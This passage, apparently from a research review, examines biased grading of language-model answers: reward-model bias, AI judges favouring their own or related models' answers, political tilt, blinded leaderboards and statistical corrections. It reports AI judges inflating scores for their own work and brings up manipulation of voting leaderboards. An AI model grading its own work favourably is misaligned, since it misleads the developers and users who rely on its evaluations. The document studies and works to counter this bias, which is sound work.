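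Correcting a reward model gives better evidence that biased grades affect truthfulness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reduced formatting biases in reward models, then used the corrected reward models to grade training data. In three of four settings, the resulting language models were more truthful on TruthfulQA than those trained with the uncorrected reward models. A formatting bias isn't a prior commitment, but the result shows that biased grades can affect how truthful a trained model is. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that even a small share of consistently biased pairs could shift a model trained on them.

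### A model that grades its own revisions

Some systems use a model's grades of its own work to decide which answers to keep. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six language models translate sentences, criticise their translations and revise them over ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score.

A graduate student marked samples of 50 translations from Yoruba into English on the same scale, from −25 to 0. Compared with the student's marks, GPT-4 overrated its own translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 after ten rounds, while Gemini's overestimate grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The student's marks showed no measurable improvement in the translations. The models' overestimates also grew on mathematics problems with known answers, so the problem was not limited to subjective judgements.

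This doesn't necessarily mean that the models favoured their own work more strongly over time. Keeping the highest-scoring version also tends to select one that the grader overrated by chance. If an impartial grader's random errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good translations would be overrated by about 4.6 points on average. The same effect could explain part of another result, in which Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points and the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9 points.

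Xu and colleagues warn that training on the highest-scoring answers could strengthen the bias, but the experiments changed only the answers and did not train a model on them. The largest Llama 2 model's overestimates stopped growing after about five rounds, while those of the two smaller models kept growing, so current models may behave differently.

### Judges and the models they helped to train

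Xu and colleagues left open whether a judge also favours other models that have learned from its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that it often does. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then acted as judges, comparing the students' answers to two sets of general requests.

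The researchers' score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges do on average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two judges, each paired with its own student. The table shows the results for students based on Mistral 7B, judged by GPT and Gemini models.

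| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers and answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers and answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

If the two students were equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 23.6% would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. On an Elo-type scale, that would be a lead of about 84 points.

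The score depends on which judges are compared. It was between 16% and 28% for pairs that included Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. Two judges with similar preferences could favour each other's students as much as their own, and this bias would not show up in the score. The score also can't show which judge is wrong when they disagree, because the comparison had no independent standard. The effect was smallest on mathematical questions, so the larger scores may be weak evidence about judgements of truth.

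Style seems to account for much of the preference. The judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance, but a trained classifier picked the right student out of three 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

All the students in the table were trained on a model's answers. Li and colleagues also trained students on grades that GPT-4o and Gemini gave to pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation, which does not need a separate reward model. The score for these students fell to 5.2%. This is the closest test of whether training a model on a grader's grades passes on the grader's preferences and so raises the marks that grader gives it. The effect seems to be much smaller than when a student is trained on the grader's writing.

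The evidence that preference leakage changes public rankings is weak. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the judge, three Vicuna models that had learned from OpenAI models' answers ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on LMArena, where people vote. With only three models, the different questions on the two leaderboards could easily explain the gap.

Two later results are more reassuring. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged two student models trained on Claude-written data to coach people on dental hygiene. If training on more of this data made Claude favour the students, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's, but no measure showed this change for both students. The test would miss any favouritism already present with the smallest amount of data. *CoEval* (2026), which ranks models using judges from several companies,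 found that dropping judges from the graded model's own company made no difference in its data.

### A political tilt from training on facts

A trained model can lean politically even if its graders did not. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. Three public reward models trained on people's preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

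The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three model sizes and four datasets, which covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by AI. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models usually favoured them more strongly. The direction of the bias still varied by topic. On the reward models' scale, left-leaning statements about labour unions scored about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones, but right-leaning statements about the death penalty scored about 0.15 points higher than left-leaning ones.

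Political content in the training data doesn't fully explain the tilt. Fulay and colleagues found such content in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the tilt appeared even after they removed it. Wording could also be responsible. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. A simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar tilt on the AI-written facts, but not on the other three datasets.

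The tilt could also come from what the models had learned before this training. On an issue such as climate change, left-leaning statements may agree with the scientific evidence more often, and a reward model trained to favor true statements might then favor left-leaning statements on other issues too. That would be an error, because an opinion on taxes doesn't become truer by resembling an accurate statement about the climate. The test itself may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and could have made one side sound more natural. Fulay and colleagues did not establish the cause.

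Follow-up work has mostly measured political lean in language models rather than reward models, so it does not settle the question. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on a German election questionnaire, which matches the trend with size. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found a considerable left lean in models trained to follow instructions, but it also found that a popular political test exaggerates this lean for some models.

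Researchers disagree about where this lean comes from. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests that it comes from the text models learn from, because models from different developers share the lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that it follows from alignment, the training that makes models behave as their developers intend. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models leaned further right before alignment and moved left afterwards. If that is generally true, the text models learn from can't be the whole explanation.

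### Loyalty to a developer

Human raters' loyalty to a developer can bias a trained model only under two conditions. First, the raters must compare answers from different developers' models. If both answers come from the same model, as they often do in training, loyalty gives a rater no reason to prefer either. Second, the reward model must be able to distinguish the favoured developer's answers from the others, usually without seeing a name. It could do this from style, since the classifier in Li and colleagues' study could identify the source of an answer. The trained model would then learn to imitate the favoured developer's style, whether or not answers in that style were more often true.

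Researchers outside the companies would struggle to detect this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public preference data does not reliably identify individual raters and usually lacks records of their working conditions. Without such records, nobody can compare the choices of raters who work for or admire a developer with those of other raters.

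## Does hiding the author remove the bias?

Hiding the author's name stops the name from affecting a grade, but a grader may still recognise the author's style or share the author's mistaken beliefs. Blinding human graders is still worthwhile, because in medical trials, assessors who knew which patients had received the experimental treatment judged it more favourably than those who didn't.

### A blind grading procedure

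Suppose a hospital wants to compare the accuracy of two models' answers to medical questions. It could blind its graders in five steps:

1. Hide the models' names and any other difference on the screen, such as a logo, a typeface or the time each answer takes to appear.
2. Decide at random which answer goes on the left, and assign the letters A and B afresh for every question. If one model is always "A", graders can form an opinion of A and carry it over to the next question.
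3. Search the answers for statements such as "I was developed by OpenAI", and either delete the statements or leave those answers out.
4. Record each grade before revealing the author, and don't let graders change it afterwards.
5. Ask graders who they think wrote each answer. This should come after the grade, because the question draws attention to the author.

Graders' guesses about which model wrote each answer help to show how well the blinding worked. With two models, graders who can't tell them apart will be right half the time. If they are right 70% of the time, they may have recognised the author of 40% of the answers and guessed on the other 60%, getting half of those right.

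A correct guess doesn't prove that a grader recognised the author before grading. She may have thought the answer excellent and named the better-known model for that reason. Asking graders what gave the author away helps to separate these cases. Wrong guesses matter too, because a grader who is sure that her favourite model wrote an answer may grade it generously even if she is mistaken.

### Two leaderboards that hide the names

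A visitor to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) writes a prompt, compares answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and learns the models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after seeing the names don't count towards the rankings. The site also draws two new models after every vote, even within the same chat, so a voter who has just learned that A was Claude can't assume the next A will be Claude.

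In SEAL Showdown, run by the data company Scale AI, people chat with a model of their choice and occasionally compare its next answer with another model's. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), they can skip a comparison only before the answers appear, so they can't skip it because they dislike the answers. The table shows how each leaderboard handles the main steps.

| Step | Arena | SEAL Showdown |
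|---|---|---|
| Hide names until after the vote | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent an advantage for one side of the screen | Adjusts scores where it found one | Adjusts scores |
| Hide length and formatting | No, but adjusts scores | No, but adjusts scores |
| Remove answers that identify the model | Discards the votes | Not described |
| Ask voters to guess the author | Not described | Not described |

Arena uses a language model to find conversations that reveal a model's identity, by looking for prompts such as "What is your name?" LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for July 2025 reports that these account for less than 4% of votes. Arena began applying the filter more consistently in January 2026, as part of an update that barely changed the rankings.

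Voters can still see an answer's length and formatting, and both are strongly related to votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. On SEAL Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent plain text when their rivals sent formatted text, and tended to rank lower.

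Loading time may also affect judgements, though the direction is unclear. Slower answers did better on SEAL Showdown, and Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that Arena voters liked reasoning models less than other models with similar benchmark scores, and attributes this to their slowness. A leaderboard could remove the cue by showing neither answer until both are complete.

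The earlier conversation is harder to hide. On SEAL Showdown, one of the two answers always comes from the model the user has been talking to, so a user familiar with its style may recognise it. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which the user picks a model by name, into blind comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns had an advantage, even though their names were hidden.

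This advantage could come from users' loyalty to a developer, but it could also arise without bias. A model may be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began, or the user may have picked that developer because its models suit their questions. Arena adjusts its scores for the average advantage, which doesn't require knowing the cause.

### Recognising a model without its name

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that Arena's voters cannot judge a model by its reputation because they vote blind. This is true only if they can't tell which model wrote an answer. Caoui found systematic differences between developers' answers on Arena. OpenAI's models have become easier to read over time and Anthropic's harder, while OpenAI's and Google's have become more assertive. Regular users could learn to recognise these differences, as well as characteristic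 errors such as inventing references in a particular format.

Developers also have some control over how recognisable their models are, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy lets them choose a system prompt. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed in simulated attacks that someone trying to manipulate a ranking can work out which model wrote an anonymous answer. Ordinary voters aren't usually trying to do this, but they may still recognise a model, and a leaderboard's operators can't measure how often that happens without asking voters to guess.

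The same gap makes a small experiment in *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) hard to interpret. In it, 117 people rated answers from four models labelled A to D, chose one model, and said how much of a $15 bonus they would pay for it. Among those who chose ChatGPT, each extra point for the beauty of its writing was associated with a bid about $3.77 higher, and Karim suggests that they recognised a ChatGPT style. But only about 20 people chose ChatGPT, and Karim looked for the same pattern in all four models, so the result could easily be due to chance. Each model also kept its letter throughout, so participants could have become attached to "Model B" without knowing which model it was.

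Hiding the names may also change little for AI judges, which can often recognise their own work. In Ansari and colleagues' test, self-preference was almost the same with and without names.

### Disguising the author

If models prefer their own answers because they recognise them, disguising those answers should reduce the preference. Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each choice. The same models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When the wrong answer was the judge's own, the judge was more likely to choose it if it recognised the answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63).

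The researchers then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the effect on four judges, and the five judges in the main experiment also improved.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, before and after | Recognised its own answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% → 66.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
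| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.7% → 68.6% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% → 36.1% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Harmful self-preference fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Small rarely recognised its own answers yet had the highest rate of harmful self-preference and the largest fall.

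Two checks suggest that the synonyms didn't simply make the answers worse. The same changes affected judges' choices much less when another model had written the answer, and people who compared 500 answers before and after the change found no difference in quality. But disguising a judge's own answer can make the judge less willing to choose it when it is right. With those cases included, six of the nine judges became more accurate overall, while DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

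Mahbub and Feng next tried a more thorough disguise by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. Mahbub and Feng suggest that, with no difference in style left, the judge identified and preferred the answer it agreed with, which in these cases was the wrong one. Alternatively, the judge may have weakened the right answer while rewriting it, perhaps because it disagreed. The human check doesn't rule this out, because it covered only the synonyms.

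Mahbub and Feng also swapped the two models' reasons while keeping their chosen options. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option when it came with their own reasoning, which the researchers take as evidence that strong models prefer their own writing. Weaker judges tended to favour the option that came with the other model's reasoning. Both results would also occur if judges preferred the better argument, since stronger models probably write better arguments.

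Rewriting an answer can change the facts that graders are supposed to check. Replacing "may cause" with "causes" can make a true medical claim false, and a model that paraphrases an answer may correct a mistake in it. Code is safer to rewrite because a computer can test the result. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs and discarded the 2% whose output changed. Two judges then compared their own wrong programs with correct ones from six other models. Restyling the programs raised the judges' accuracy in eight of the 12 pairings of judge and opponent and left it the same in the other four. With prose, someone who isn't grading should compare each rewritten answer with the original.

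### Grading in a fresh conversation

A developer can partly blind a model to its own work by pasting the answer into a new conversation. This removes the cue behind self-attribution bias, because the answer no longer appears in the model's own turn. It also removes the model's earlier reasoning, which might cause it to repeat a mistake.

A model that judges its own answers in a new conversation still has the knowledge and writing style it had when it wrote them. Mahbub and Feng's judges saw the answers in a separate prompt, which presented them as two answers the user had found, and still often chose their own wrong answers.

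Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, 8 because of slips such as a dropped minus sign and 12 because it has learned something false. If it checks its answers in a new conversation, it might catch all 8 slips, but it would probably approve the other 12 answers because they match what it learned. A different developer's model could catch some of those 12 if it hasn't learned the same falsehoods.

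### The costs of blinding

When a grader can't check an obscure claim, the author's record may be the best guide to whether it is true, and blinding hides that record. The hospital could ask graders for a second verdict after revealing the author. It would use the blind verdicts to compare the models and the second verdicts to decide which answers to rely on. The difference between the two would also indicate how much the author's name affects graders, although those who want to appear consistent might change their verdicts too little.

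Some of the cues that identify a model are also evidence about its answer. Removing links would hide a model's citation style, but it would also make invented sources harder to catch. A grader checking whether an AI system ran the tests it reported needs to see its record of tool use, which may reveal which product it is. Putting every citation in the same format and giving similar tools the same names would hide some of these cues without removing the evidence.

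Speed, memory and layout matter to someone choosing a product, but they don't make an answer true. A company that cares about both accuracy and the product's appeal can ask one group to mark plain-text answers for accuracy and another to rate the full product. The plain text must preserve the content of tables and equations, or the first group will mark down answers for information that the conversion removed.

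### Which commitments blinding can address

Blinding is most useful against graders' opinions of a model or its developer, as long as they don't recognise the model in some other way. It can also stop a financial stake from influencing how an employee reads an answer, but only if she grades a mixture of answers from her company's model and its rivals. If she knows all the answers come from her company's model, removing the model's name hides nothing. Blinding also doesn't stop the company from choosing a lenient rubric or publishing only its best result.

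People usually remember what they have written, so someone else should grade it. An AI judge may have no memory of writing an answer, but it can still recognise its own style or accept the answer's mistakes as correct. Using a different model as the judge avoids self-grading, but it doesn't remove any mistakes the two models share.

Hiding the author doesn't stop an earlier verdict from biasing the grader. To prevent that, the hospital would need a new grader who hasn't seen the verdict. A grader's beliefs about the claim can also still bias the judgement, because the grader has to read the claim to judge it.

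## Can the bias be corrected when the author cannot be hidden?

A developer can often correct a biased judge's average score by having trustworthy experts re-mark a random sample of the answers. This doesn't show which of the remaining answers the judge got wrong, and any bias the experts have carries over into the corrected score. Attempts to make the judge itself less biased have had mixed results, and the one with the largest effect probably made the judge less accurate.

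*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* found that disguising a judge's own answers only partly removes its preference for them, so the bias can still need correcting after a developer hides the names.

### Estimating a judge's bias

An AI judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good, because it scores everything generously, or because it favours itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate these explanations by comparing the judge's scores with human scores for the same answers. They model a judge's score, *J*, as follows:

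*J* = *α* + *δ* + *β* × *H* + *γ* × own + *λ* × family + *η* + *ε*

- *H* is the average score that human raters gave the answer, and *β* is how strongly the judge's scores follow it.
- *δ* is the judge's general leniency or severity, *α* is a starting level common to all judges, and *η* is an adjustment for the criterion, such as correctness or conciseness.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it didn't, so *γ* is the judge's bias towards itself.
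- "Family" is 1 if a related model wrote the answer, as when GPT-4o judges GPT-3.5, so *λ* is the bias towards relatives.
- *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain.

In the paper's illustration, *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If human raters score the judge's own answer and another model's answer 0.5 each, the judge scores its own 0.65 and the other model's 0.40.

To estimate these terms, the researchers had nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored each answer on six criteria, including factual correctness, completeness and helpfulness.

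The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings predicted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-bias was larger on correctness than on the other criteria, so the bias affects more than matters of taste.

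Spiliopoulou and colleagues show the estimates only in graphs, but they describe a gap of 0.02 as comparable to the self-bias they found. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias that small could change which of two good models ranks first.

A developer can correct a judge's scores by subtracting *γ* from those it gives its own answers and *λ* from those it gives related models' answers. But this lowers the scores of all of a model's answers by the same amount, so the judge gets no better at telling that model's right answers from its wrong ones. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 raised its ratings more for failing patches than for working ones, and subtracting a fixed amount would not remove that difference.

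The method assumes that the human scores are unbiased, but random errors in them can also distort its estimates. Suppose *β* is really 0.8, but noise in the human scores makes it look like 0.4. If the judge's own answers are truly 0.05 better than other models' answers, a fair judge would score them 0.04 higher, but the equation predicts a difference of only 0.02. The method counts the other 0.02 as self-bias, which is as large as the bias the paper reports. The same error would make a weak model seem biased against itself.

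Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. Their raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although such measures can be misleading when nearly every answer gets a high score. It is somewhat reassuring that they found a similar pattern when they replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges in a model family they weren't testing. Noise in the human ratings also can't easily explain why Llama 3 8B rated its own answers harshly, because it did so most when judging faithfulness to the source text, where people saw little difference between the models.

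### An audit of 1,000 answers

When human grades are scarce, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend prediction-powered inference, which combines many AI grades with a few human ones. In the simplest version, an audit, an AI judge might mark 820 of a model's 1,000 answers true, and experts would then grade a random 100 of those answers.

| | Experts say true | Experts say false |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says true | 72 | 9 |
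| Judge says false | 2 | 17 |

The judge accepted 81 of the 100 answers and the experts accepted 74, so the judge's acceptance rate was 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7 points from the judge's overall figure of 82% gives a corrected estimate of 75%.

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the experts disagreed. Each answer scores +1 if only the judge accepted it, −1 if only the experts did, and 0 if they agreed. The mean score is 0.07 and the variance is 0.11 − 0.07², or about 0.105. The standard error is √(0.105/100), or about 3.2 percentage points. It falls to 3.1 if the estimate is only for these 1,000 answers, because the experts have already marked a tenth of them.

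The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 69% to 81%. For its accuracy on new questions of the same kind, the interval is 68% to 82%. These figures are approximate because there were only 11 disagreements. The judge's grades are useful despite its bias, because without them the experts would have to mark about 170 answers to get an interval as narrow.

A developer comparing models needs a separate audit for each one. Suppose the judge overrates its own answers by 12 points and a rival's by 2, and the experts' sample contains equal numbers of both. The average correction is then 7 points, and subtracting it from both models' scores leaves the judge's own model with the same false 10-point advantage. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore advise dividing the answers by criterion and by whether a model from the judge's own family wrote them.

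If the experts are biased, the audit's estimate will be biased too. Suppose they admire the developer and wrongly accepted 6 of the 74 answers they marked true, but made no other mistakes. Then only 68 of the 100 answers were true, so the judge's figure was 13 points too high and the right estimate is 69%. The audit still gives 75%, because it estimates the share of all 1,000 answers that these experts would accept. Having them mark more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The experts should therefore use ground truth wherever it exists. They should also grade blind if possible, which is easier to arrange in an audit because only 100 answers have to be disguised by hand, not 1,000.

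### Asking for evidence before a verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make judges less sensitive to labels by changing how they reach a verdict. Five small models compared pairs of summaries written by the same language model. In each pair, one summary was labelled "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. The summaries were nearly equal in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

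The researchers compared three procedures:

- *Direct:* the judge picks the better summary or declares a tie, and briefly explains why.
- *Structured chain of thought (SCoT):* the prompt tells the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- *Proof-Before-Preference (PBP):* the judge first writes notes on the same four criteria, quoting passages to support them, without giving a verdict. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and combines the scores into a verdict.

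The table shows how often each judge chose the summary labelled "LLM", first with the labels hidden and then with them shown.

| Judge | Direct | SCoT | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5% → 5% |

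Showing the labels raised this share by an average of 42 points under the direct prompt and 64 points under SCoT. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that SCoT strengthened the bias. But judges using the direct prompt never declared a tie, so their share started near 50% and had less room to rise. With the labels shown, four of the five judges chose the "LLM" summary less often under SCoT than under the direct prompt.

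Better evidence against SCoT comes from a test in which the researchers padded one summary with repetition or made it sound more confident. This raised the altered summary's share of wins by 8 to 14 points under SCoT, against 4 to 11 under the direct prompt and no more than 2 under PBP. SCoT may have failed because the judges did little reasoning. The published prompt lists the criteria but asks for the verdict before the explanation.

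PBP's results look excellent, but the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons. Although a tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, a judge that always declared a tie would also show no label effect. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how often PBP finds the better summary when one is clearly better. The judge also sees the labels while writing its notes, so a label could still influence which passages it quotes.

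The paper's results for swapped labels conflict. In one set of counts, judges using the direct prompt still chose the same summary 75% to 100% of the time after the researchers swapped the labels, which they wouldn't have done if they simply preferred the label "LLM". In another set, their choices moved 21 to 25 points towards the other summary. The experiment is better evidence that labels affected these judges' choices than that the judges favoured a particular label.

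### Comparing one quality at a time

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also told judges to consider separate qualities before deciding, but they tested self-preference without labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored answers to 100 general requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased of the 20 models, chose its own answer 74% of the time and a given answer from another model 43% of the time, a self-preference of 31 points.

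The new prompt told judges to choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then overall. It reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with a strong self-preference. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning without these five criteria sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

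Yang and colleagues say accuracy remained "comparable" but give no figures. They also measured it only on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, so their test would not show whether a judge had become worse at close comparisons.

It isn't clear that the judges made the five comparisons. The paper describes a majority vote across the five qualities, but under the published prompt the judge had to give a single overall choice and no other text. A developer using this method should make the judge write down all five choices. To judge truth, the developer should use only the choice about accuracy, since an answer can win on depth, logic and clarity and still be false.

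### Changing the judge's internal activity

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the bias by changing the judge's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations when the judge gave biased and unbiased verdicts, and calculated the average difference. They then added this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the judge compared new answers. They made a second kind of vector by adjusting its numbers step by step until the judge gave the verdicts they wanted.

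The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three models from other developers decided which summary was better. The table shows how many of the judge's original verdicts each method reversed. A good method would reverse all the verdicts in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

| Method | Chose its own worse summary | Chose its own better summary | Chose GPT-3.5's better summary |
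|---|---|---|---|
| Average vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Further training on the panel's choices | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering reversed up to 97% of the judge's unjustified choices. But the average vectors also reversed about 90% of the justified ones, so they mostly made the judge choose the other summary, regardless of which was better.

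The effect on accuracy depends on how common each kind of verdict is. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the judge wrongly chooses its own summary 30 times, rightly chooses its own 40 times, and rightly chooses the other summary 30 times. Its accuracy is 70%. With the authors hidden, the average vector would lower this to about 57% and the adjusted vector to about 65%. Further training would raise it to about 78%, although the researchers may have tested the judge on some of its training examples.

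A prompt warning the judge about self-preference corrected none of the judge's unjustified choices. Similarly, judges told to ignore their own beliefs still used them.

Some of the "unjustified" choices may also have been reasonable. People who checked 283 of the panel's decisions agreed with 80% of them overall, but with only 44% of those that overruled the judge. The overruled cases were probably close calls, and summary quality is partly a matter of taste. Even so, a method that reverses nearly all of the "unjustified" choices may be removing disagreement with the panel rather than bias.

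### Panels of judges from different developers

That panel had judges from three developers but still wasn't a reliable standard for the contested cases. A panel can still reduce the effect of a bias that only one judge has. If one of five judges overrates its own model by 10 points and the other four are unbiased, the average is only 2 points too high, and leaving that judge out removes the error. Since GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, a panel should exclude every judge from the graded model's family.

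A panel can't remove errors that its members share. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false answers. If their errors are independent, a majority of three judges accepts about 10% of false answers, and a majority of nine accepts about 2%. But suppose half of each judge's errors are on false answers that every judge accepts, such as those repeating a common misconception. Three judges then accept 13% of false answers, and nine still accept 10%.

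AI judges from different developers may share errors because they learned from much of the same text, or from one another's answers, so agreement within a panel isn't enough to show that a verdict is right. A developer can look for shared errors by giving the panel false answers with known corrections and counting how many of them every judge accepts. If that number is high, adding more judges will help less than giving them a way to check answers, such as running code or searching a reliable source.

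### Choosing and paying human raters

A developer could recruit equal numbers of people who admire a company and people who distrust it, but their biases cancel only if they are equally strong. If admirers overrate the company's model by 10 points and sceptics underrate it by 4, a balanced group still overrates it by 3. Nobody seems to have measured whether balanced recruitment makes grades of models' answers more accurate. Beck and colleagues found that sceptics of AI marked more strictly, so the mix of raters could matter. If the developer records raters' attitudes beforehand, it can estimate how much grades vary with attitude instead of assuming that the biases cancel.

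Declaring a financial interest doesn't by itself make a rater fairer. Forensic experts often failed to see their own vulnerability to bias, so asking raters whether they own shares in the company is more useful than asking whether they can be impartial. The developer could then exclude those with a stake or estimate how the stake affects their ratings. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say their method can measure other biases, provided there is an independent standard and a set of comparable answers that the bias doesn't affect. The "own" term in their equation could, for example, be changed to record whether the rater works for the developer, but staff and outsiders would need to mark the same answers.

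Applying the idea behind PBP to people would mean requiring raters to quote a source or name a failed test before giving a verdict. Others could then check whether the evidence supports the verdict, but the rater might be just as biased. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. Raters could also be asked for the best evidence against their verdict, but AI judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often listed such evidence and still gave a one-sided verdict.

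There is little evidence so far that paying raters for accuracy helps. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' study had no clear effect. Payment could even encourage leniency if most of the answers used to check raters are correct. If 95% of them are correct, a rater who approves everything scores 95%, while one who accepts 95% of the correct answers and catches 80% of the wrong ones scores only 94%. If half of the answers are wrong, the first rater scores 50% and the second scores 87.5%, so the more careful rater earns more.

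In *Play Favorites*, 92% of the human raters' marks for correctness fell within the range given by a more experienced team, but the two groups' average marks had a correlation of only 0.37. Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks, such as answers with the words in reverse order. These checks catch careless raters, but an attentive rater who favours one developer would pass them.

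Paying raters to agree with one another would be even riskier. If most of them trust a famous model too much, a rater who notices a mistake in its answer would earn more by marking the answer correct.
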